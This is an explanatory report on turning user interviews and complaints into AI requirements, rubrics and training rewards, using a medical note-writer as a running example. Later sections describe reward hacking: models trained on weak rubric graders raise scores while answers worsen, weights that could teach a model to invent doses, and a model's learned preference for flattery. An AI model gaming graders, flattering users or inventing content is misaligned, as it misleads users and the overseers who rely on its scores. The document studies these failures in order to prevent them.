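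The 2025 trial consisted of 10-to-15-minute text interviews with 1,000 people from a range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Among the 1,000, 86% said AI saved them time, and 55% expressed anxiety about its effect on their future. Of the scientists, 91% wanted more help from AI in their research, but a lack of trust was the main obstacle in 79% of their interviews.

Participants liked the format. Afterwards, 97.6% rated their satisfaction 5 or higher on a scale of 1 to 7, and about 97% gave similar ratings to how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) treats such ratings as evidence that people find an interview clear and comfortable, not that their answers are deep, complete or accurate. Anthropic also recruited the participants from platforms where people take part in studies for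 pay, so they may have been more at ease with such tools than most workers.

### How wishes about productivity became wishes about time

In December 2025 Anthropic invited Claude users to a larger study, and 80,508 people in 159 countries completed an interview within a week. Every interview covered the same main questions. One was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Others asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and how its development might go against what the person valued. Claude improvised the follow-ups, and then Claude-based classifiers sorted the transcripts. They gave each person one main wish but as many worries as the person had raised, so the two halves of this table aren't comparable:

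| Most common wishes | Share | Most common worries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better or more meaningful work | 18.8% | Unreliable output | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with organising life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Decline of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Poor laws and oversight | 14.7% |

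Smaller groups raised conflicting concerns, with 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted and 10.8% worried that it is too agreeable and fails to push back.

Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what achieving their wish would make possible, some gave answers that weren't about work. A wish to automate emails turned out to be a wish for more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said being more efficient had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less mental effort on clients' problems and have time to read more books.

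The two versions of the wish would lead a developer to measure different things. Faster emails satisfy the first version even if the user's employer responds by assigning more work. In the same interviews, 18% of people described illusory time savings, and nearly all of them spoke from experience. A freelance programmer in France said the ratio of work to rest "hasn't changed at all".

The follow-up may have uncovered a deeper preference, or it may have helped to produce one. Asking people what a wish would make possible encourages them to name something beyond it, and few will answer that they want to send emails for their own sake. Anthropic's 11.1% figure is the share of people whose main wish was free time, and doesn't show how many changed their answer after the follow-up. Researchers could count those changes by classifying the first answers separately. To test whether the follow-up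 helped to produce the preference, they could leave it out for a random half of the participants and ask both halves to rank several outcomes a week later.

Anthropic accepts that two other features of the study could have made the answers more positive. The participants were active Claude users who had found enough value in it to continue, so people who had given up on AI are missing, and the interview asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic argues that the order of the questions can't explain everything, because the link between hopes and fears varied by subject. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it, while other links were weaker. This supports the finding that hope and fear go together in the same person, but it doesn't remove the possible bias from the percentages.

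Claude was also asking people about AI when Claude itself was their main example of it. Some spoke to the interviewer as the product they had been using, like the South Korean user who had talked "more with you" during the trouble with a friend. People may criticize a product less harshly when they are talking to it, although some still complained about Claude in the published quotations.

Having Claude sort the answers adds another uncertainty. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale tried a language model on their 1,500 answers and found that it assigned values more freely than a person did, which raised the counts. Human coders aren't a firm standard either, since two of them reached a kappa of only 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Anthropic's ranking of worries may well be sound, but its figures are not precise to the decimal places given.

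### How AI interviewers compare with people

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned university students to a text interview with either an AI or one of two human interviewers, who were trained but not experts. The analysis covered 41 interviews, all about seeking help with academic work. The AI and human interviews took similar amounts of time, but the AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected 65% more text. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale. The humans' interviews averaged 3.8 and the AI's 3.6. This difference could be due to chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points.

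Students were allowed to skip questions, and five of the 20 interviewed by the AI did so, 22 times in all. Nobody skipped a question from a human interviewer. Those who skipped may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or grown tired of its constant probing. The AI was a small model that ran on the researchers' own computers, and a current commercial model might do better.

*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2025), an earlier small experiment with students, also found AI interviews comparable in quality to interviews conducted by people. In *Conversations at Scale* (2025), Geiecke and Jaravel built an open-source interviewing tool. Sociology PhD students who read its transcripts rated them about as good as an average human expert's, according to Social Science Space's *Our Open-Source Tool Allows AI-Assisted Qualitative Research at Scale* (2024). However, Wuttke and colleagues cite research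 in which experts obtained richer material than AI interviewers did.

Probing may explain part of that difference. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 428 turns by a voice interviewer running on a 2025 version of GPT-4o. Only 4.9% of the turns asked for an example or more detail about something the person had said. More than a quarter of the turns with a question contained several at once, although the interviewer had been instructed not to do this, and people often answered only the first. The 15 participants felt less social pressure than with a human interviewer but also said they went into less depth. Depth matters for research on preferences because *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), an analysis of 343 interview transcripts, found that answers explaining why something mattered to the person were more likely to be of high quality.

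In the largest test, Jabarian and Henkel (2026, *Voice AI in Firms*) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an AI or a human interviewer, and human recruiters then decided who received offers. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive one. The AI apparently drew out information that recruiters found useful, but this may not carry over to people describing what they want from a chatbot, who have different reasons to talk than applicants trying to impress an employer.

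Researchers can rarely check whether an interviewer obtained the truth, because they don't know it themselves. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* avoided this problem by showing 78 children aged six to eight a film and then questioning them about it. Human interviewers came up with the questions for some of the children, and ChatGPT did so for the others, with a researcher relaying its questions. The two groups gave similar amounts of correct information, but ChatGPT's questions led to less false information overall. Researchers have no comparable record of what a person wants, so a similar test for preferences would have to use something like the later choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment, and the same doubt would remain about whether those choices are the right standard.

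An AI interviewer can also change between studies. Wuttke and colleagues had prepared their instructions for GPT-4o when OpenAI released GPT-5. In trials, GPT-5 wandered off the subject and asked so many follow-ups that interviews ran far too long, so the researchers kept GPT-4o for their 571 respondents. A developer that repeats its user interviews every year with its latest model will find it hard to tell whether different answers reflect a change in users' wishes or just the change of interviewer.

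## From accounts to written requirements

The developer now knows that its note-writing software drops medication schedules, and has some idea of what doctors want instead. Engineers still can't work from "notes should handle medication properly", because two of them could read the same note and disagree about whether it complies. OpenAI sets a useful standard for the rules in its Model Spec. One reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader can tell follows or breaks the rules, except in some borderline cases. By that standard, "be honest" is a good value but an incomplete rule, since it doesn't settle what to do when honesty conflicts with warmth. OpenAI settles that conflict by asking for politeness but ruling out flattering white lies.

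### Working through one complaint

The team begins by coding the complaints. "It left out how to come off the drug" might get the labels "medication" and "omission". The same labels would also fit a complaint about an omitted painkiller, so the team should keep the doctor's own words beside the labels.

Next, the team separates the symptom from the suspected cause. The symptom is that the note lacks the reduction steps the doctor dictated. The suspected cause, "It drops things when I talk fast", goes in a separate column for an engineer to test. Clinicians who used Hyperscribe, the real note-writer described earlier, complained that treatment plans were too brief, in one case a single sentence. Shah and colleagues responded by changing how the software detects instructions, rewriting prompts and letting users customise the output. They also had to explain some configuration problems to customers,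 and a requirement to "fix the detection step" would not have helped those customers.

The team then states the wanted behaviour in terms of what a person could see in the note or on the screen. The doctor's nine words support at least three requirements:

- *Record*: the note gives the new dose at every dose change the doctor dictates.
- *Flag*: if the doctor reduces or stops a drug and the note does not give the dose for each step, the screen shows a warning before the doctor signs.
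- *Never infer*: the note contains no dose, date or interval that nobody said aloud.

These guard against different dangers: losing something the doctor said, leaving a gap that nobody notices, and inventing an instruction. In many consultations one note could meet all three. But suppose the doctor tells a patient, "You're on twenty milligrams now. Go down by five each week until you're off it." The software could produce any of these drafts:

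| Draft | *Record* | *Flag* | *Never infer* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reduce by 5 mg each week until stopped", with no warning | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| "15 mg for a week, then 10 mg, then 5 mg, then stop", with no warning | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| "Reduce by 5 mg each week until stopped", with a warning | Fails | Passes | Passes |

No draft can pass all three, because *Record* requires a dose of 15 mg and nobody said "fifteen". It would help to ask the doctor, "When you say 'down by five each week', should the software work out the weekly doses?" Asking "Do you want complete notes?" would not help, because almost any doctor would say yes.

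Suppose the doctor says yes, because a colleague covering on a Friday shouldn't have to do sums on the phone. The second draft is then right, and *Never infer* needs an exception for simple arithmetic on figures the doctor dictated. If the doctor had said no, because the last few steps depend on how the patient is coping, the second draft would be dangerous. *Record* would then have to settle for the doctor's own words. After the first answer, the team might write:

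> When the doctor dictates a reduction, the note gives the dose for each step. The software may calculate a dose only if the doctor stated the starting dose, the size of each step and the interval. If any of these is missing, the note keeps the doctor's words and the screen shows a warning.

The team also has to decide where the rule applies. A patient may mention coming off the same drug last year, which belongs in the history, not the plan. Hyperscribe's engineers had a similar problem and changed a prompt to distinguish past from current medication orders. The team also has to decide whether it counts as dictation when the patient reads the schedule aloud and the doctor just agrees. A clinic that puts schedules in a separate letter may need a setting that turns the rule off.

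A change meant to suit users can be applied too widely, as happened at OpenAI in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. By mistake, it also reduced the time on the Extended setting, which people presumably choose because they want the model to think for longer. OpenAI restored that setting on 4 February.

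With the scope fixed, the team can write a test. Some test cases should reward the software for doing nothing, or it could pass by showing a warning on every note. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave a pair of examples like this for an assistant watching live video. If a cook walks out of shot and leaves food on a lit stove, the assistant should stay silent. If dark smoke then rises from the pan, it should speak up. OpenAI counts both the early warning and the later silence as violations. For the note-writer, the team might record these lines:

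| Words in the recording | What a passing note contains |
|---|---|
| "You're on twenty milligrams now. Go down by five each week until you're off it." | 15, 10 and 5 mg for a week each, then stop, with no warning |
| "Bring it down in the usual way." | The doctor's words, no doses and a warning |
| "Last year I came down by five a week," from the patient | No reduction in the plan and no warning |
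| "You're on twenty. Down by ten, sorry, five, each week." | Steps of 5 mg only |

The set should also include the recording behind the original complaint. If the current software passes the test on that recording, the test does not detect the fault the doctor complained about.

Finally, the team shows the people who complained the rule and some example notes, and asks them to think of a consultation in which following the rule would produce a bad note. The doctor who prefers a separate letter can object at this point, and so can a patient who needs the schedule on paper. Their objections may lead the team to revise the scope or write a different requirement.

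The clinicians who wrote rubrics for Hyperscribe each compared three to five versions of a note, chose the best and the worst, and wrote criteria that would separate them. They consistently found treatment decisions, including medication changes, hard to turn into criteria, and one said the results tended to be too generic for some situations. When the notes were very similar, one clinician felt pushed to find "a distinction without a difference". A team that writes requirements from such comparisons may enforce details that don't matter to anyone.

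### What one company did with 107 comments

The clearest record of complaints leading to changes comes from Hyperscribe's live feedback. Between September and December 2025, clinicians submitted 107 comments during or after real consultations. Shah and colleagues linked each to an internal investigation and sorted the results into the six kinds listed earlier. They published counts for only 19 outcomes:

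| Subject of the comments | Comments | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Chart entries missing or incomplete | 42 | 2 fixes, 2 requests for local settings, 2 explanations to the customer |
| Controls and flow of the session | 22 | 3 fixes, 2 requests for new features |
| Too much or too little detail | 18 | 5 explanations to the customer, 2 requests for local settings |
| Confusion about who was speaking | 8 | 1 fix |
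| Praise | 26 | None |

Some comments covered more than one subject, so the rows add up to more than 107. The most common outcome with a published count was an explanation to the customer, with seven cases. The company used this category when the software was working as designed but the clinician had expected something else, such as a field that filled itself in. There were six engineering fixes, four requests for local settings and two requests for new features. Shah and colleagues give no counts for cases that needed more information from the clinician or a longer technical investigation. In their example of a longer investigation, data crossed from one patient to another for reasons the team had not established.

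"Working as designed" means that the company judged the software by its own specification, not by what the clinician expected. That can be fair, but five of the seven explanations concerned the level of detail, which the company also let users adjust with their own instructions and examples. Complaints about detail therefore led to a way for each user to set their own requirement rather than to a shared one.

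Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that the fixes worked. Comments about brief plans, for example, nearly stopped after a release in November. But these figures only describe what clinicians wrote, and the published outcomes are undated, so neither can show whether fixes became more or less common relative to explanations.

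The monthly comment counts may also be very small. Eleven errors among 14 comments would give September's percentage, and six among 20 would give December's, although larger numbers in the same proportions would too. The clinicians were early adopters, and any who had given up on the product would have stopped commenting.

Better underlying models may explain part of the improvement. When the company tested successive versions on its 823 cases, the median score stayed between 83% and 84% through changes to the prompts, the data format and the method of detecting instructions. The detection change did improve weaker notes, raising the lower quartile from 50.0% to 58.5%. The median then rose to 94.7% in the version that used newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shah and colleagues accept that this suggests the models contributed more than the engineering, though the scores don't reflect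 the redesigned recording buttons.

### From public votes to a constitution

A developer can also ask the public for principles before anyone complains. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Before adding a statement, participants had to vote on 30, or on all of them if there were fewer.

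Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They then used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups and scored each statement s by its *group-aware consensus*:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

This multiplies the estimated probabilities of agreement in each group g, so that a large group can't outvote a small one. Suppose 80% of participants belong to the large group. If 95% of them agree with a statement and 40% of the small group do, overall agreement is 84%, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was about 0.72, equivalent to about 85% agreement in both groups.

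The researchers based that cut-off on the constitution Anthropic was already using for Claude, not on the votes. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95. They had not modified their training method and wanted to reduce the risk that it would fail on a very different document.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them to suit the training method, in which a model compares possible responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but the rewording altered the meaning. Every response could fail the original standard, but the new version has the model choose one even if all of them are rude.

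Selecting by consensus probably also favours vague statements. Hardly anyone votes against a statement that chatbots should be respectful, while a rule about what a chatbot should say on abortion would divide people. OpenAI wants the rules in its Model Spec to sharpen disagreements instead of hiding them behind agreeable language, but selecting by consensus tends to hide them.

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. To find out whether this made a difference, the researchers trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions:

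| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language questions | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

The difference in helpfulness was well within the margin of error. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored higher on harmlessness, and the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant. By the usual Elo formula, that difference means winning about 53% of comparisons. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes.

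That model also matched the opinions of American political groups less closely than the other model did, by two to three percentage points across the spectrum. Huang and colleagues believe this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to the principles about impartiality. People had asked for a chatbot that does not take sides, and its answers to an opinion poll will therefore not resemble theirs.

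None of these tests measures whether the model followed its constitution, and Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this. They did find suggestive examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence that the landing was real, and the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, after reading both constitutions, so the examples don't show how often the models behaved differently in ordinary use.

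### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge particular responses rather than make general statements. It surveyed about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about ideal behaviour, with four possible responses to each. They ranked the responses, explained their choices and rated some ready-made criteria, and could also write their own.

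Participants did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their views with it indirectly, by having GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

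The 80% agreement depends on the model that ranked the responses as well as on the Spec's text. The Spec leaves room for interpretation, so another model might rank the responses differently. OpenAI also notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranker. It may therefore sometimes have agreed with participants because it had learned what people like, regardless of the Spec.

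OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed rules. In the first, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a person can't read enough responses to use the second method on a much larger survey.

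The proposals then went through internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the survey could not reveal. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's results, gives an example of each kind of decision:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the assistant may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the candidate, party or topic | Adopted | It clarified a rule that already allowed general persuasion |
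| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI needed more research and product work on safeguards |

OpenAI (2025) included the clarification about broad audiences in the October 2025 version of the Spec but still did not allow tailored persuasion. Its guidance for political campaigns also prohibits individualised messages, even if a person checks them before they are sent.

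The reason for refusing tailored persuasion shows a limit of the survey. Participants ranked four responses to one prompt, so they were judging what would help in one conversation. They weren't considering what would happen if a campaign sent a million such messages, and OpenAI didn't ask them to. Nor did they weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence. OpenAI may well have been right to hold back on both tailored persuasion and erotica, but participants could have considered the same risks if the company had described them.

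The proposal on erotica had earlier support. OpenAI acknowledges in the October Spec that many users and developers had backed a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024. Earlier in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon allow "erotica for verified adults", as Fortune (2025) reported. In the Spec published on 27 October, OpenAI still prohibited erotica in most contexts but said it was exploring how to allow it. By March 2026 the AI industry was moving away from such material, judging by the headline of Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026).

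OpenAI credited the survey with several improvements in its September 2025 update to the Spec. It did not mention the process in its notes on three later updates, the last in August 2026, though it said in March 2026 that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

The company did return to some of the participants. 685 of them, along with 297 new participants, ranked new responses to prompts the returning participants had seen before. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the criteria from the first survey could predict these rankings. When the criteria favoured one response over another, people preferred that response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the criteria captured part of what people wanted. The study did not ask participants about the proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI had acknowledged that it never checked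 those changes with them.

### Where accounts get lost inside organisations

Some requests reach people who can't act on them. Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because rewriting a constitution can't give a model current news. That was reasonable in a research project. In a company, the same request could go to the team that connects the chatbot to a search engine, but only if someone passes it on. Participatory projects run from outside, like the workshops on the housing algorithm, are even less able to get requests acted on.

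Practitioners in the WeAudit study worried about reading large numbers of accounts, which also takes expert time. Shah and colleagues put the cost of a rubric at about $29.50 if a clinician writes it and $0.02 if a model does. Some OpenAI staff knew what each part of the Spec was meant to say, but they could not check hundreds of thousands of rankings, so a model interpreted the Spec until the internal review. A company under pressure to save money will be tempted to let models do most of the work of turning accounts into requirements, but OpenAI's automated method missed the point about suicidal intent.

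Merging many wishes into a short list removes some of them. Hitzig and colleagues' full collection has about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15 per prompt, and they also made a shorter version with at most four per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the response to leave out moral and religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The short list contains neither criterion, so an engineer who saw only that list would not know that people had disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues published both versions, so others can recover the omitted criteria.

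Commercial and legal concerns can change which accounts get attention. Some WeAudit practitioners had bad publicity in mind, and McGregor describes lawsuits. If a company avoids writing down how its products hurt people, an engineer may receive the instruction "show a warning when the schedule is missing" without the patient's story behind it. The engineer would then have little basis for judging an unforeseen exception.

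Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, but a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The company also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect rules that users and developers can't override. These include the rules on erotica and political manipulation. The public may therefore have the most influence over defaults that users can already change by instructing the chatbot.

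Even an approved rule may not describe what the product does. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and says that training can lag behind the text or teach something inconsistent with it. If the note-writer's developer worked the same way, the doctor could read the new rule about reduction schedules, dictate a schedule that afternoon and still find it missing from the note.

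## From requirements to training objectives and tests

The team behind the note-writing software now has a written rule about dose reductions. The rule has no effect until somebody builds it into the product, and the team can do that in several ways:

| Route | What the developer does | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time instruction | Adds the rule to the text that the model receives with each transcript | The exact wording, which the developer can change within hours | Reliability, because the model's habits stay the same and the rule competes with other instructions |
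| Regression test | Reruns saved recordings on each new version | The original case and a clear pass or fail | Any effect on the model, and any situation outside the saved set |
| Training examples | Trains the model to reproduce good notes for chosen recordings | Details nobody wrote down, such as where a schedule goes | The reason for each detail |
| Rubric item | Has another model grade practice notes against the rule | The wording, and a separate score for this rule | Whatever the rule omits or the grader misreads |
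| Reward model | Trains a scoring model on people's choices between notes | Judgements that people struggle to put into words | The reasons for the choices, and differences between the people |

Cabrera and colleagues retrained their glasses detector on photographs chosen based on people's explanations of its errors. However, a model can learn the wrong lesson from training examples. If every example note with a schedule is also long, the model may learn to write long notes.

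Developers usually combine several approaches. An instruction can go out the same day, while training takes longer but should make the behaviour more dependable. The regression test shows whether either has worked, provided the team keeps the test recordings out of training. Otherwise, a pass may only mean that the model has learned those recordings.

### Choosing the weights

The simple rubric score introduced earlier counted every criterion equally. Most rubrics let the developer decide how much each one matters. Shan and Shao give the general form, in which the reward R is a weighted sum:

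$$R=\sum_i w_i\,r_i$$

Here r_i is the response's score on criterion i, and w_i is that criterion's weight. The score can be pass or fail, which is easy to add up but coarse. It can also be one of several levels, which Shan and Shao regard as a compromise between a checklist and a written critique.

Earlier, a short note without the reduction schedule tied with a two-page note that included it. Weights can break the tie in either direction:

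| Criterion | Short note | Full note | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the drug | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gives the current dose | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Records the reason for stopping | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Invents nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Fits on one page | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Gives the dose for each step | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| **Reward for the short note** | | | **0.85** | **0.70** |
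| **Reward for the full note** | | | **0.75** | **0.90** |

Training favours the note the doctor complained about under the first weights, and the note the doctor wanted under the second. Both notes pass the first four criteria, so only the last two weights affect the ranking.

The second set of weights fixes the complaint but could train the model to invent doses. Suppose the doctor says only "Bring it down in the usual way." A one-page note that invents nothing gives no doses, so it fails the last criterion and scores 0.70. A one-page note with an invented schedule fails "invents nothing" but passes the last criterion, and scores 0.85. The team could prevent this by applying the last criterion only when the doctor stated the necessary figures, and counting it as a pass otherwise. The note without doses would then score 1, and the note with the invented schedule would still score 0.85.

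### Turning a constitution into scores

A team can debate six weights, but a general chatbot needs far more criteria. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored items. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the items, and the researchers revised them over several rounds. They wanted items that covered a broad range of behaviour and each measured one thing. A higher score had to mean more of that thing, so excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback became two items instead of opposite ends of one scale. A grader also had to be able to judge each item from the information available.

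Some faults can't be identified from a single response. A chatbot that agrees with its user may be flattering them, or the user may be right. For such items, the grader compares the response with the model's answer to the same question without the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance changes.

The researchers used only 89 of the items because many others rarely came up in the experiments. They had three open models rank possible responses according to the constitution, then calculated the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. Gemma's weight on flattery was positive, so training on its rankings would have rewarded flattery, which the constitution explicitly discourages. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing, but here the researchers could see the weight and change it.

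They then tested whether changing a weight changes behaviour. Each model rated the same poem or mathematical solution after a user said they liked it and again after a user said they disliked it. Penalising flattery substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, even for written arguments, which the training did not include. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. Someone therefore has to decide how much safety to give up for helpfulness, even when a constitution includes both.

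Separate scores also limit how much bias a reward model learns from biased judgements. The researchers added gender stereotypes to a set of preferences about job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by sex, but no item for which sex should benefit.

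Gaebler and colleagues trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring response from a fixed pool, so it could not search for new ways to score highly. They leave open what would happen under reinforcement learning, which allows such a search.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* expresses the problem as a sum. If J is the score from a model that grades responses, then *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives

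$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where r_true is the real quality of the response, B is the effect of the grader's biases, such as a liking for long answers, and ε is random error. Training raises J. If a model can raise B more easily than r_true, its score can climb while its answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation when a score that was useful at first stops being so. Nobody can observe r_true directly, so experiments use a stronger grader in its place.

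Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model to answer medical and scientific questions. One version learned from a fairly inaccurate grader and another from a more accurate one. A panel of three leading models then scored the answers using the same rubrics. With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. In the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader newly marked as passed early in training, and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

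The graders made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers, and each could affect the note-writer. They passed a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, for example by accepting "15 mg for a week" as the whole schedule. They gave credit for things the response implied but didn't state. They also accepted a related idea in place of the exact one, such as "reduce gradually" for a list of doses. The team could reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting "gives the dose for each step" into one criterion per step.

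A better grader reduced these mistakes but exposed a fault in the rubrics. On the medical questions, a panel using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

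Mahmoud and colleagues found a likely reason in the rubrics. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can mislead. The evidence is a correlation, and the researchers did not rebalance the rubrics to test the explanation. The judges were also language models, not patients or doctors. But complaints tend to produce this kind of rubric. For example, "It left out the schedule" becomes a reward for including the schedule. A developer who converts a hundred complaints about omissions this way should expect longer notes with more errors.

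Developers have several partial remedies. The usual training objective, as Shan and Shao give it, already subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[\,R(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how far the trained model's responses have drifted from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a standard template is less likely to earn full marks. *RubricArmor* proposes repairing defects in the rubric before training begins. Leaving out criteria at random can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, so the team would still have to think of it or hear about it from a user.

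### Scores and written feedback

A reward model can learn from an expert's scores, written comments, or both. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compared these options on two tasks with no right answer: writing short stories and planning AI safety experiments. A strong model played the expert. A weaker model wrote the stories or plans, and a copy of it learned to grade them.

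The researchers first trained the writer directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 of them, and treated the improvement as the maximum possible. They then measured how much of that improvement the writer could achieve with the weaker grader:

| Grader | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model with the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker model with a rubric based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35% | About 35% |
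| Weaker model trained on the expert's written feedback | 80% to 100% | 100% |

With the untrained grader, the expert's opinion of the work rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps. The first row reports the result from just before the fall, a point the researchers found by having the expert check the work at intervals. Without those checks, a developer would have kept training and ended up with a worse model. Rewriting the rubric after the decline did not help much.

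The kind of feedback made a large difference. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores failed within 200 steps in every round, despite having as much data as the best grader trained on written feedback. In a smaller test, the grader learned as much from written comments alone as from comments and scores together. A score of 60 doesn't show whether the plot or the dialogue was at fault, so the grader has to infer the cause, and the writer can exploit its errors.

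Even the best grader needed new feedback as training went on, because the writer kept producing new kinds of work. For the note-writer, this suggests asking doctors about notes from its latest version instead of relying on last year's complaints. However, Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a language model that wrote a detailed critique every time, whereas the doctor wrote nine words.

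### How useful users' own remarks are

Most users never write a critique, but many comment on an answer as they continue the conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot to label an axis on a chart, for example, implies that the label was missing. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such remarks in two public collections of conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained some feedback, most of it negative.

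User praise can be an unreliable training signal. Messages that led to praised responses were slightly more toxic than average, and in some of these conversations users were praising the model for agreeing to a harmful request. A developer who rewarded every praised response would also reward the model for agreeing to such requests.

The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways and had GPT-4 grade the results on two sets of test questions. These are the scores for training data from WildChat, the collection closer to everyday use:

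| Training | Short questions (MT-Bench): Vicuna, Mistral | Long, detailed questions (WildBench): Vicuna, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09, 3.09 | 26.0, −19.0 |
| Towards praised responses and away from criticised ones | 6.15, 5.08 | 24.3, 11.7 |
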